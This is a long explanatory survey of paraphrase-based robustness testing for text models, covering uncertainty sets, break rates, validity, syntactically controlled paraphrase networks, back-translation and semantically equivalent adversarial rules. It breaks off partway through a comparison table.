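# Paraphrase-based uncertainty sets: syntactic rewriting, back-translation and language-model rewriting as tests of text-model robustness

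## Rewordings as a worst-case test

A text model is robust to paraphrase if rewording the input without changing its meaning doesn't change the model's answer. Researchers test this by having a machine reword sentences and running the model on the results.

Take the sentence "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and three rewordings of it:

- Watching a child suffer brings no pleasure.
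- Nobody enjoys seeing a child suffer.
- In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure.

Most readers would call all four negative. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues ran the original and the last rewording through a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative. It correctly labelled the original negative but labelled the rewording positive. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this error because it usually contains each thought in only one wording.

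That classifier is small and old, but much larger models have the same weakness. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly and reworded each one five times. For about a quarter of the questions in one dataset, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to at least one rewording that kept the meaning.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters, written $\theta$, that make the average loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that grows as the model's output for input $x$ gets further from the right answer $y$. Robust optimisation replaces the loss on $x$ with the worst loss over a whole set of altered versions of $x$:

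$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

The set $U(x)$ is the uncertainty set, a term that *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) applied to the neighbourhood of each training example. The inner maximum picks the member of $U(x)$ with the highest loss. The outer minimum picks the model parameters that give the lowest average of these worst-case losses over the data.

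Suppose the classifier's loss is 0.1 on the original sentence about the child, 0.1 and 0.2 on the first two rewordings, and 2.3 on the last. Under the usual loss function, a loss of 0.1 means the model gave the right label about 90% probability, and 2.3 means it gave about 10%. Ordinary training on the original uses the loss of 0.1 for this example, while the robust objective uses the largest loss, 2.3.

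Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula the standard way to think about attacks on image classifiers. They pointed out that it is attractive because a small worst-case loss for an input means that no allowed change to that input can fool the model. The guarantee covers only what $U(x)$ contains, so a model can be perfectly robust over a badly chosen set and still fail on the sentence a user types.

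For images, a convenient choice of $U(x)$ is a small ball around the picture, for example all pictures in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small number $\varepsilon$. A computer can check membership with one subtraction per pixel. It can also search the ball efficiently, because the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted such a search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This was decent evidence that the search was finding something close to the worst case, although it could not rule out a much worse point elsewhere in the ball.

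None of this carries over to text directly. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) observe in *Small Data, Big Noise* that a sentence is a sequence of discrete symbols, so nobody can add 0.01 to the word "pleasure". A common workaround is to add the number to the sentence's embedding, the vector the model uses to represent it. But distance between embeddings is a poor guide to meaning. Cohen and colleagues found that deleting a single letter can split a word into unfamiliar pieces and move the vector far outside the ball, though a human reader would hardly notice the typo.

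Counting changed words does no better. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words but mean the same thing. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" changes only one word but reverses the advice. So a ball small enough to exclude such reversals would also exclude most of the interesting paraphrases.

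### What counts as a paraphrase

Someone testing a text model still has to state a threat model, which specifies the allowed changes to the input and what the adversary knows. The obvious choice is to allow any rewording that keeps the meaning. These rewordings form what can be called the ideal paraphrase set, which contains every sentence that competent readers would accept as meaning the same as the original for the task at hand. This is the right uncertainty set in principle, but it is vague, and a more carefully worded definition would not make it precise.

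In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy (2013) note that logicians require paraphrases to be strictly equivalent, while linguists mostly accept approximate equivalence, which Bhagat and Hovy call quasi-paraphrase. In their example, a school's buses "seat" or "cram in" 40 students each. The two wordings give the same number but express different opinions of the buses.

They listed 25 kinds of change that produce quasi-paraphrases, applied nearly all of them to ten sentences each, and asked two annotators whether the results were paraphrases. Synonym substitutions passed 95% of the time, and changes from active to passive voice passed 85% of the time. Replacing the operator of a machine with the machine ("the pilot took off", "the plane took off") passed only 30% of the time. Replacing an event with its likely outcome passed 70% of the time, a category that includes changing "Google is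 in talks to buy YouTube" to "Google bought YouTube". The individual percentages are rough because ten sentences per category is very few. The agreement between the annotators is probably more informative. Their kappa score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is respectable agreement, but the annotators still disagreed on a good many pairs.

Some of the disagreement goes away once the task is specified. "Seat" and "cram in" are interchangeable for a system that answers questions about bus capacity, but not for a sentiment classifier. In a similar example from Wahle, "my chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" can replace each other in many conversations, but disliking chihuahuas is no evidence of disliking dogs. Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* and found 25 tasks called paraphrasing,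 some requiring the same meaning and some only a similar one. They conclude that results from paraphrase collections are not comparable unless researchers say which condition applied, which they usually don't.

The sentence about the child has this problem too. The original has "a child" and the machine's rewording has "the child", which suggests a particular child. A strict logician would reject the rewording, but the difference doesn't affect the sentiment, so the classifier's failure is real.

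### Generators and samples

Nobody can list the ideal paraphrase set, so researchers produce candidate paraphrases with a generator, meaning a system and its settings. Three kinds of generator are relevant here. Paraphrase networks, such as the one Iyyer and colleagues built, learn to rewrite a sentence into a requested grammatical form. Back-translation systems translate a sentence into another language and back to change its wording. General-purpose language models follow an instruction to reword the sentence while keeping its meaning.

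A generator defines a probability distribution over sentences. It produces some rewordings often, some once in a million runs, and some never. The distribution depends on both the system and its settings, so changing the instruction or the amount of randomness technically gives a different generator. The probabilities are usually unknown, but anyone with access to the generator can sample from it as often as their budget allows.

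In practice, the worst case is taken over a finite set of generated paraphrases that have passed a semantic filter. The filter is a similarity score, a language-model judge or a human vote that discards candidates whose meaning has changed. Cohen and colleagues explicitly use a finite set: they ask a language model for $k$ variants of each training example, treat those $k$ sentences as the uncertainty set, compute the loss on each and train on the worst. This finds the exact maximum loss over the $k$ sentences, but not necessarily over all valid paraphrases.

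A finding about a sample of paraphrases may not hold for the distribution they came from or for the ideal set, though the three are easily confused. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) audit whether further training has made a model less reliable on reworded questions. Their notation separates the set of valid paraphrases, each generator's distribution, and the candidates an auditor has tried. They state that a search that finds no failure does not establish that there are none.

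### False members and missing members

A sampled set can differ from the ideal set by including sentences that are not paraphrases (false members) or by omitting valid paraphrases (missing members).

False members are common even when the generator is a capable model with clear instructions. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, had GPT-4o reword mathematical theorems in eight ways, one of which was to replace logical connectives, for instance "if and only if" with "exactly when". Of the 15 rewordings of this type that they audited, 47% were wrong. This is a small sample of one difficult type, so it should not be taken as a general error rate. But even a few wrong paraphrases can change a benchmark's rankings. Thomas and Thomas found four among 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

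Rewordings missing from the set are harder to illustrate, since nobody has looked at them. A careful author can only say that they were not tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether rewording prompts changed language models' decisions. Two judges screened every rewrite on four criteria, and either could exclude it. Across the 262 remaining prompts, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their decisions. The paper limits this claim to the rewrites it tested and adds that the result does not show arbitrary rewording to be harmless.

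A strict filter like that one lets through fewer rewordings that change the meaning, but it very likely rejects some good paraphrases too. Generating paraphrases involves a similar trade-off between preserving meaning and varying the wording. Yu and colleagues compared several generators on one set of questions. The small model Qwen3-4B kept the meaning 98% of the time, according to a language-model judge, but mostly by producing near-copies, and it scored 0.40 on a measure of diversity. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity but kept the meaning only 65% of the time. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 kept the meaning 96% of the time and scored 0.88 for diversity, so better generators can reduce the trade-off.

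Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, faced a version of this problem with images. Real changes in lighting or weather are nearly impossible to write down as equations, so they trained a generator on pairs of original and altered pictures. Their first criterion was that the generator's set contain something close to every real alteration, and their second was that the generator give real alterations a high probability. A set that is far too large would meet the first criterion because it leaves nothing out. The second discourages such sets slightly, because probability given to unrealistic alterations is unavailable for real ones. Both criteria can only be checked against observed pairs, so neither measures how well the generator handles alterations that nobody collected.

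The two errors push a robustness measurement in opposite directions. If every sampled sentence is a true paraphrase, the worst loss over the sample cannot exceed the worst loss over the ideal set, so the test can make the model look more robust than it is. A false paraphrase can make the model look less robust than it is, because a model should change its answer when the question has changed. When both errors are present, the measured loss alone is not enough to tell whether it is too high or too low.

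### Validity, break rate, failure probability and certificate

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads 100 film reviews and labels 80 correctly. A generator then produces five paraphrases of each of the 80, 400 in all. The classifier mislabels 40 of the paraphrases, which come from 24 different reviews.

The **break rate** is the share of correctly handled inputs for which at least one sampled paraphrase makes the model fail. Here it is 24 out of 80, or 30%. It excludes the 20 reviews that the classifier got wrong in their original wording, so that ordinary errors are not counted as sensitivity to wording. The break rate depends heavily on the number of paraphrases per input, because trying a sixth paraphrase can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Comparing break rates from studies that tried different numbers of paraphrases is close to meaningless.

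**Validity** is the share of generated examples that people judge to have kept the original label or meaning. If human readers check the 40 paraphrases that caused errors and decide that 30 still have the original sentiment, validity is 75%. The corrected break rate depends on which reviews the ten invalid paraphrases belong to, so multiplying the break rate by validity, which gives 22.5% here, is not right in general. If the ten were the only failures for ten different reviews, 14 reviews are validly broken, or 17.5%. If each belongs to a review that also has a valid failure, all 24 broken reviews still count and the break rate stays at 30%. Iyyer and colleagues broke 41.8% of their sentiment examples, and crowd workers judged 77.1% of a sample of the paraphrases responsible to be valid. For the same reason, those two figures do not determine how many examples were validly broken.

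Measured validity also depends on which rewordings people check. Those that cause model errors probably include a higher share that aren't true paraphrases, so the validity rate among them is likely to be lower than the rate for everything the generator wrote.

An input's **failure probability** is the chance that one paraphrase drawn from a stated generator makes the model fail on that input. The 40 errors in 400 draws give an average of about 10% over the 80 reviews. If all the reviews were equally fragile, five draws each would break about 41% of them ($1 - 0.9^5$). Only 30% broke in the example, which suggests that failures cluster in certain reviews. Real data can show the same pattern. In the GPT-5 experiment, a single rewording caused an error for 9.9% of the questions, so equal fragility would again predict about 41% broken after five attempts, but Yu and colleagues measured 26%.

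Each of the 56 reviews that passed all five paraphrases might have a failure probability of zero, or it might have one of 2%. At 2%, five draws would pass without a failure about 90% of the time, and 100 draws about 13% of the time. More draws tighten the estimate for this generator but give no information about sentences it never produces.

A **certificate** is a proof that a model's output is the same, or correct, for every member of a stated set. For the surviving review, running the classifier on all five paraphrases amounts to a certificate for those five sentences only. To cover a larger set, someone has to describe it precisely enough for a verifier, a program that constructs such proofs, to analyze the whole set at once. Researchers can do this for sets made by swapping words for listed synonyms. The ideal paraphrase set has no such description, since membership depends on what readers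 would accept. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) therefore certifies stability only over a declared, finite family of edits, and an auditor who adds edits to the family can weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it.

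## Generating paraphrases to a chosen sentence structure

The rewording "In watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" came from the syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN), a program by Iyyer and colleagues. The user supplies a sentence and a grammatical outline, in this case a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. Earlier programs of this sort relied on handwritten grammar rules and could produce only a few structures, whereas SCPN learned from examples. Better generators have since replaced it, but much of the later work keeps part of its design.

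### Training data and templates

Training SCPN required a very large number of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different grammar, and nobody had written such a collection by hand. Iyyer and colleagues used ParaNMT-50M, a set of over 50 million pairs that two of them had built from an existing corpus of English sentences and their Czech translations. The two had machine-translated the Czech sentences into English to get a second version of each original sentence.

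Some of these 50 million pairs differ by only a word or two, but many also differ in structure. To find out how, the researchers ran both sentences in each pair through a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical tree. SCPN learned to produce the second sentence of a pair from the first sentence and the second sentence's tree. It also trained on each pair in reverse, to offset the translation system's tendencies.

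The parser's tree for "She drove home.", written on one line without the words, is (S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.)). S is the whole sentence. It contains a noun phrase (NP), which is a pronoun, and a verb phrase (VP), which is a past-tense verb followed by another noun phrase. Trees for longer sentences can run to hundreds of symbols, and few users would want to write one for every paraphrase, so SCPN accepts a parse template, which keeps only the top two levels of the tree. The template for "She drove home" is a sentence made of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, which also fits "The old man next door sold his car".

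Feeding templates straight into SCPN worked badly. The network had come to rely on the full tree for the length of the output and the order of its clauses, and with only a template it tended to write short, formulaic sentences that lost the meaning. The researchers therefore trained a second network of the same design to turn a template into a full tree. The process has two stages:

1. The parse generator reads the original sentence's tree and the requested template, and writes a full tree for the paraphrase.
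2. SCPN reads the original sentence and the new tree, and writes the paraphrase. It can copy words directly from the original.

Not every sentence fits every template. When SCPN was given an unsuitable template for "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", it produced "look at the time the thief comes". Two automatic filters remove some of these bad paraphrases. One requires the paraphrase and the original to have an n-gram (short word sequence) overlap of at least 0.5. The other requires their sentence embeddings to have a similarity of at least 0.7. The embedding model was itself trained on ParaNMT-50M, so it may miss errors that are common in that collection.

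### How well the outputs followed instructions

Crowd workers rated 100 filtered outputs made from templates, with three workers per output. They judged 62.3% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% to be ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% not to be paraphrases. For plain back-translation, 17.7% were not paraphrases, so controlling the structure barely reduced quality.

The test conditions favored SCPN, though. The templates came from real paraphrases of the same sentences, so each sentence was known to have a paraphrase of the requested form. When an attack applies the same popular templates to every sentence, some sentences may have no such paraphrase, and the share of bad outputs could be much higher than 18.3%.

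Only 51.6% of SCPN's outputs matched the requested template exactly, or 64.5% when it received the reference paraphrase's full tree instead of a generated one. The generated trees matched their templates 99.9% of the time, but they could differ from the reference tree at lower levels, and Iyyer and colleagues suspect that these differences made SCPN less accurate. Exact matching is a strict test, because one extra phrase counts as a failure. A paraphrase with the wrong structure is still usable in a robustness test, but researchers can't then claim to have tested the model on all the requested structures.

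### Breaking two classifiers

Iyyer and colleagues attacked classifiers for two tasks. The first was sentiment classification on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains sentences from film reviews, many of them complicated. The second used SICK, a dataset of paired short, simple sentences, where the classifier predicts how the two are related, for instance whether the first entails the second (if the first is true, the second must be too). The researchers reworded only the first sentence of each SICK pair.

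For each example, they used ten templates drawn at random from the twenty most common in ParaNMT-50M. For comparison, they took the ten most probable outputs of an English-Czech-English back-translation system. They then added paraphrases of the training sentences to the training data, retrained the classifiers and attacked them again.

| Task | Generator | Validity | Broken before retraining | Broken after retraining |
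|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SCPN | 77.1% | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| SST | Back-translation | 68.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| SICK | SCPN | 77.7% | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| SICK | Back-translation | 81.0% | 20.4% | 11.2% |

SCPN broke about twice as many sentiment examples as back-translation and about two thirds more entailment examples. The validity figures come from 100 adversarial examples per generator and task, so gaps of three or nine points could easily be due to chance. Still, the figures give no reason to think that SCPN broke more examples by producing more invalid ones.

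The break rates may understate the problem because they appear to be shares of all held-out examples, including those the classifier already got wrong, which no paraphrase could break. The SST classifier was about 83% accurate, so the break rate among correctly labelled reviews would be close to 50%.

### Why back-translation mostly changes words

The two generators learned from closely related data but produced very different rewordings. A typical back-translation turned "every nanosecond of the new guy" into "each nanosecond from the new guy". A translation system looks for the most probable output, which often follows the order of the input. The next most probable outputs tend to be the same sentence with another word swapped. In tests on ParaNMT-50M, 28.7% of back-translations had exactly the same template as the original sentence, and only 11.1% had the template of the reference paraphrase.

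A further experiment suggests that SCPN's structural changes come from the tree and not from the training data alone. Iyyer and colleagues trained a version of SCPN without the tree as input, and 38.6% of its outputs kept the original template, a higher share than with back-translation. SCPN was likely to keep the original words, since it could copy them and the overlap filter removed paraphrases that shared too few.

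The researchers tried to make back-translation more varied by using a search method that favours diverse outputs, but crowd workers judged 49% of the results not to be paraphrases.

### What retraining on the paraphrases achieved

Retraining on SCPN's paraphrases cut the break rate by a quarter on SST and by about two fifths on SICK. Accuracy on the original test sets barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.0% on SST and from 82.1% to 82.7% on SICK. Retraining on back-translations helped on SICK but not on SST, where accuracy fell to 82.3%.

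Iyyer and colleagues caution that the training paraphrases used the same templates as the attack, so the experiment shows robustness only to those templates. A classifier might have learned to handle sentences that begin with a prepositional phrase and still fail on a structure the templates don't cover.

In a later experiment, reported in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, Huang and Chang (2021) trained classifiers on paraphrases from their own generator, SynPG, and attacked the classifiers with five SCPN candidates per example. The break rate fell from 46.7% to 39.6% on a sentiment task and from 58.3% to 33.9% on an entailment task, but this time accuracy also dropped, by 3.0 and 2.5 points respectively. The templates used for SynPG were a subset of SCPN's, so this experiment doesn't answer the caveat either.

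### Quiz questions

The crowd workers who checked SCPN's adversarial examples had to choose a label, such as positive or negative, so a paraphrase could lose some of the original's meaning and still pass. In one published example, the original review praises a film as "moody, heartbreaking" and also praises its style. The paraphrase keeps the part about style but drops both adjectives, and a reader could still label it positive.

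A paraphrase of a quiz question needs to preserve its clues. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tried SCPN on Quizbowl, an academic competition whose questions are paragraphs of clues about a person, work or thing. SCPN handles one sentence at a time, so they paraphrased each sentence separately. The results were often ungrammatical or repetitive, or had lost information. Even when they made the task easier by using only the shortest sentence of each question, only six of 200 paraphrases kept all the original information.

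Small changes can do a lot of damage, as the failures show. An elegy "on the death of john keats composed by percy shelley" became one "on the death of percy shelley". In another clue, "The sorrows of young werther" became "the sorrows of mr. werther", and the second half, about *Faust*, disappeared. Wallace and colleagues had not expected SCPN to lose so many names, since it can copy words from its input. Their example of a success, "he hired marco polo" for "he employed marco polo", changes a verb and keeps the sentence structure.

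The validity figures of 3% here and 77% on SST are compatible because the two tests used different text and asked the judges different questions. Quiz clues contain many names, and the judges required a paraphrase to keep every piece of information. For a task like this, almost all the sentences in SCPN's sampled set are invalid paraphrases.

### Better networks and better-chosen templates

Later researchers worked on the network and on the choice of template. SynPG mainly removed the need for paraphrase pairs. It trains on ordinary sentences, splitting each into an unordered collection of words and a grammatical tree and learning to rebuild the sentence from them. To paraphrase a sentence, it combines the same words with a different tree. People judged 23.7% of its outputs not to be paraphrases, against 14.0% for back-translation. But 28.9% of its outputs were grammatical paraphrases that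 matched the requested structure, against 11.0% for back-translation.

This approach loses the meaning carried by word order. Given only "dog", "cat" and "chased", the network has to guess which animal did the chasing. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations* (2022) reports that SynPG confuses subjects with objects, and adds a graph of the sentence's meaning to its generator's input to prevent this. *ParaAMR* (2023) uses such graphs to produce training data with several differently structured paraphrases per sentence. A generator trained on that data performed better than generators trained on other paraphrase collections. *PIP* (2023) trains a prefix, a small component added to a pretrained language model, to carry the requested tree.

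The most informative comparison comes from Sun, Ma and Peng (2021), in *AESOP*. Their generator, AESOP, starts from BART, a language model that had already learned from large amounts of text. It also chooses templates for each sentence separately. It looks for sentences with similar trees in its training data and samples from the templates that their paraphrases had. Sun and colleagues generated ten paraphrases for each of 50 sentences from two datasets and asked crowd workers which were valid:

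| Generator | Templates | Valid, Quora questions | Valid, ParaNMT sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Ten fixed templates | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| AESOP | The same ten | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| AESOP | Ten chosen per sentence | 65.0% | 70.6% |

SCPN's figures are far worse than the 18.3% failure rate from 2018 would lead one to expect. In this test, the templates were not known to suit the sentences, and all ten outputs counted, without filtering out the bad ones. Most of the improvement on Quora questions came from the stronger network. On ParaNMT sentences, choosing the templates added another 21.6 points.

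Even when templates are chosen well, the lower-ranked ones produce fewer valid paraphrases. On Quora questions, every paraphrase from AESOP's top-ranked template was valid, but validity was 84.3% over the top seven templates and 65.0% over all ten, which implies about 20% for the last three. A search for the worst case among all ten therefore includes some sentences that aren't paraphrases.

Sun and colleagues also attacked BERT, a pretrained model much stronger than the 2018 classifiers. They collected paraphrases that BERT seemed to get wrong after getting the original right, and had people relabel them. BERT's predictions matched the new labels on 18.6% of the sentiment examples, so most of the apparent errors were real. On the entailment examples they matched 46.9% of the time, which means that in nearly half of the apparent errors the paraphrase had changed the correct label and BERT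 had predicted the new one.

These relabelled examples partly test the 2018 caveat, because they come from a different generator with different templates. Retraining BERT on SCPN's paraphrases raised its accuracy on the sentiment examples from 18.6% to 46.5%, close to the 48.5% from retraining on AESOP's own paraphrases. This gain overstates how well the training transfers, because the set consists of sentences that the original BERT got wrong, and almost any retrained model would do better on those. On the entailment examples, SCPN's paraphrases raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, against 11.5 for AESOP's.

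Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Quality-based Syntactic Template Retriever for Syntactically-controlled Paraphrase Generation*, trained a model to predict how good a paraphrase each template would yield. Choosing templates this way raised the similarity between paraphrase and original on Quora questions to 0.834, from 0.814 with the most common template and 0.728 with a random one. They also asked Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose language model, to paraphrase the same questions without a template. Its paraphrases scored 0.851 and shared fewer word sequences with the originals. By 2023, then, testers who didn't need an exact sentence structure could get good paraphrases without a template.

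### Asking a language model for a structure

Language models are much less reliable when the structure does matter. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, gave GPT-4 full grammatical trees with question marks in place of the words and asked it to fill them in. Its sentences matched the tree exactly 17.55% of the time, and 19.54% with five worked examples in the prompt. It often added a word. For example, one tree fit "There is always a chance", but GPT-4 wrote "There is clearly a big problem", which has an extra adjective. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may well do better. These figures also aren't comparable with SCPN's 51.6%, which required a match on only the top two levels of the tree.

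They solved this by controlling the sampling. The program writes several partial sentences in parallel, and after each word a tagger estimates how well each one fits the tree. The program then drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. With suitable word proposals, this raised the overlap between requested and actual trees to about 93 out of 100, from 12 for the small model GPT-2 and 35 for Llama 3 8B. For paraphrasing, the method is limited because it starts from a tree with no source sentence, so nothing ties the output to a given meaning. It also needs the full tree, so it can't work from SCPN-style templates.

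Language models follow instructions in ordinary words more easily than they follow a syntax tree, at least for simple changes. In *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024), people judged ChatGPT successful 82% of the time when the prompt asked for a change of word order. It did worse at changing how clauses nest inside each other, for which Wahle reports success rates between 20% and 50%, depending on the prompting method.

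Most recent experiments take this approach. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) asked ChatGPT for loose paraphrases with a different structure, then discarded those whose word overlap with the original was 0.65 or more. SCPN's filter instead discarded paraphrases with too little overlap. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) used a stricter prompt, which asks the model to switch between active and passive voice without changing anything else and lets it answer "not applicable". SCPN had no such option when a template didn't suit the sentence.

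Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, used a parser to find which of eight structural changes each sentence allowed, such as active to passive or "gave him the book" to "gave the book to him". Their program picked one of the allowed changes at random, and Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the sentence accordingly. In a separate set of rewrites, the same model replaced words with synonyms and kept the structure. They tested 23 language models on both sets. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points with the synonyms and 1.64 points with the structural changes.

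This seems to reverse the 2018 result, in which structural changes did more damage than changes of wording, but the two experiments measured damage differently. The 2018 experiment counted an example as broken if any of up to ten paraphrases failed, while Kostić and colleagues compared average accuracy on one rewrite per question. Newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in an average, so the model could have changed many more answers than the drop of 1.64 points shows.

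The synonyms are also suspect. Llama was prompted to preserve technical terms, yet in the published example it changed the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". These terms might confuse a psychology student too. On SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, the researchers protected the answer text from substitution, and the gap nearly closed. Scores for overlap with the right answer fell 3.38 points when words changed and 2.72 when structure changed. SQuAD is a different task, so this isn't conclusive, but damaged terminology probably explains a good part of the MMLU gap.

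## Back-translation and semantically equivalent adversaries

Back-translation broke fewer examples than SCPN in the 2018 comparison, but translation models can also be used to evaluate paraphrases, because they assign a probability to every candidate sentence. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) generated paraphrases with translation models and used a threshold on the probabilities to decide which ones counted as equivalent. Their uncertainty set therefore has an explicit definition, whereas most paraphrase tests have only a list of samples.

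### A paraphrase score from translation models

The score starts from $P(x'|x)$, the probability that a round trip turns sentence $x$ into sentence $x'$. Ribeiro and colleagues took the method from *Paraphrasing Revisited with Neural Machine Translation*, by Mallinson, Sennrich and Lapata (2017). They trained models to translate between English and Portuguese on two million sentence pairs, and between English and French on one million. The calculation has four steps:

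1. Translate $x$ into several candidate sentences in each language, and record how probable each translation is.
2. Translate all the candidates back into English together, one word at a time. Each candidate gives a probability for every possible next word.
3. Average these probabilities within each language, with more weight on the more probable translations, and then average the two languages.
4. Multiply the averaged probabilities of the words in $x'$.

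Using several translations protects against a bad one, and against a French sentence that drops part of the English meaning. Mallinson and colleagues compared such probabilities with people's similarity ratings for about 26,000 pairs of words and short phrases. The best version, which went through German and Czech, had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the ratings, compared with 0.41 for an older method based on phrase tables. So the probabilities track meaning, but only moderately well.

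The raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences. Suppose one sentence has 19 perfect paraphrases and the model spreads its probability evenly over them and the original, so that each gets 0.05. Another sentence has a single perfect paraphrase, which gets 0.5. The paraphrases are equally good, but a cutoff of 0.1 would accept the second sentence's paraphrase and reject all 19 of the first's. Ribeiro and colleagues fixed this by dividing by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

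$$S(x,x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x'|x)}{P(x|x)}\right)$$

In the example, every paraphrase now scores 1. To choose a threshold, the researchers asked crowd workers which candidates had the same meaning as the original, and took the value that best separated the accepted candidates from the rejected ones. It was 0.0008. The uncertainty set is therefore

$$U(x) = \{x' : P(x'|x) \ge 0.0008 \cdot P(x|x)\}$$

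A sentence $x'$ belongs to the set if the round trip is at least 1/1,250 as likely to produce $x'$ as to return the original. Anyone with the translation models can check whether a sentence qualifies, which nobody can do for the ideal paraphrase set. The inequality is exact, but its connection to meaning depends on the translation models and on one group of crowd workers.

### Searching for a changed answer

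The program finds candidates with beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the few most probable partial sentences at each step. It then runs the model under test on the candidates until the answer changes or the score drops below the threshold. It uses only the model's answers, so it works on models whose internals are secret.

One of the tested models answers questions about pictures. Asked "What color is the tray?", it correctly answered "pink", but it answered "green" to all four of these rewordings, listed from the highest score to the lowest:

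- What colour is the tray?
- Which color is the tray?
- What color is it?
- How color is tray?

The first two rewordings keep the meaning. "How color is tray?" isn't grammatical, and "What color is it?" is vaguer than the original, though Ribeiro and colleagues considered it close enough to be useful. They call a rewording that keeps the meaning but changes the model's answer a semantically equivalent adversary, or SEA. They started only from questions the model had answered correctly, so every SEA produces a wrong answer.

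A search that stops at the first changed answer is enough to compute a break rate, but it doesn't find the highest loss in $U(x)$, which the min-max objective requires. Beam search can also miss members of the set.

### From single adversaries to replacement rules

A developer has little time to read thousands of SEAs, so the program generalises them into search-and-replace rules. It proposes replacing "What" with "Which" based on the pair "What color is it?" and "Which color is it?". It also proposes narrower rules that include the neighbouring word, such as "What color" to "Which color", and versions that use a part of speech in place of a word, such as changing "What" to "Which" before any noun.

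Many of these rules are bad. Replacing every "What" with "Which" turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". The program therefore discards any rule unless at least 90% of its outputs pass the semantic threshold. From the remaining rules it selects a set $R$ of at most $B$ rules, where $B$ is the number a person is willing to read, to maximise

$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R}\ S(x, r(x)) \cdot \mathrm{SEA}(x, r(x))$$

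Here $r(x)$ is the sentence after applying rule $r$, and $\mathrm{SEA}$ is 1 if the result is a semantically equivalent adversary and 0 otherwise. The inner maximum means each sentence counts once, however many rules break it. For example, one rule might break sentences 1, 2 and 3, a second might break 1 and 2, and a third might break only 4. The best pair is then the first and third rules.

Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, but the objective is submodular, meaning that a rule never adds more to a set than to any subset of it. For objectives like this one, a greedy method that repeatedly adds the rule with the largest gain always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

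Some of the rules it found were embarrassingly simple:

| Task | Rule | Correct answers flipped | Example of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | "?" to "??" | 3% | "How long is the Rhine??": "1,230 km" became "more than 1,050,000" |
| Questions about pictures | "What" + noun to "Which" + noun | 3.9% | "Which color is the jet?": "gray" became "white" |
| Questions about pictures | "color" to "colour" | 2.2% | "What colour is the jet?": "gray" became "blue" |
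| Film reviews | "is" to "was" | 4% | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive became negative |
| Film reviews | "movie" to "film" | 2% | "Yeah, the film pretty much sucked": negative became positive |

The picture model's training data contained no questions that began with "Which", which probably explains that failure. The percentages understate how fragile the models are to each change because they are calculated over all sentences, including those the rule doesn't change. In a reading-group post, Nie (2019) points out that if only 2.2% of the questions contained "color", the spelling rule would be making the model fail on every one of them.

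### Comparing the program with people

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the method with people in two studies. In the study of single adversaries, crowd workers had ten attempts to reword each of 100 examples per task that the model had answered correctly, and saw immediately whether its answer changed. Other workers then rated how well the best attempt and the method's top-scoring adversary preserved the original meaning. The method produced a valid adversary for 36% of picture questions and 26% of film reviews, compared with 34% and 25% for people. When workers picked the closest in meaning of the method's top five candidates instead of writing their own, the rates rose to 45% and 33%.

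These figures are more useful than most break rates because they count only failures on rewordings that people accepted as equivalent. They are also lower bounds, since they leave out valid adversaries further down the list.

For the study of rules, 26 students, graduates and professors with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten replacement rules per task. They then judged 20 of the program's rules and accepted those that they thought kept the meaning. The table gives the share of the models' correct predictions that each set of rules flipped, and the time it took:

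| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
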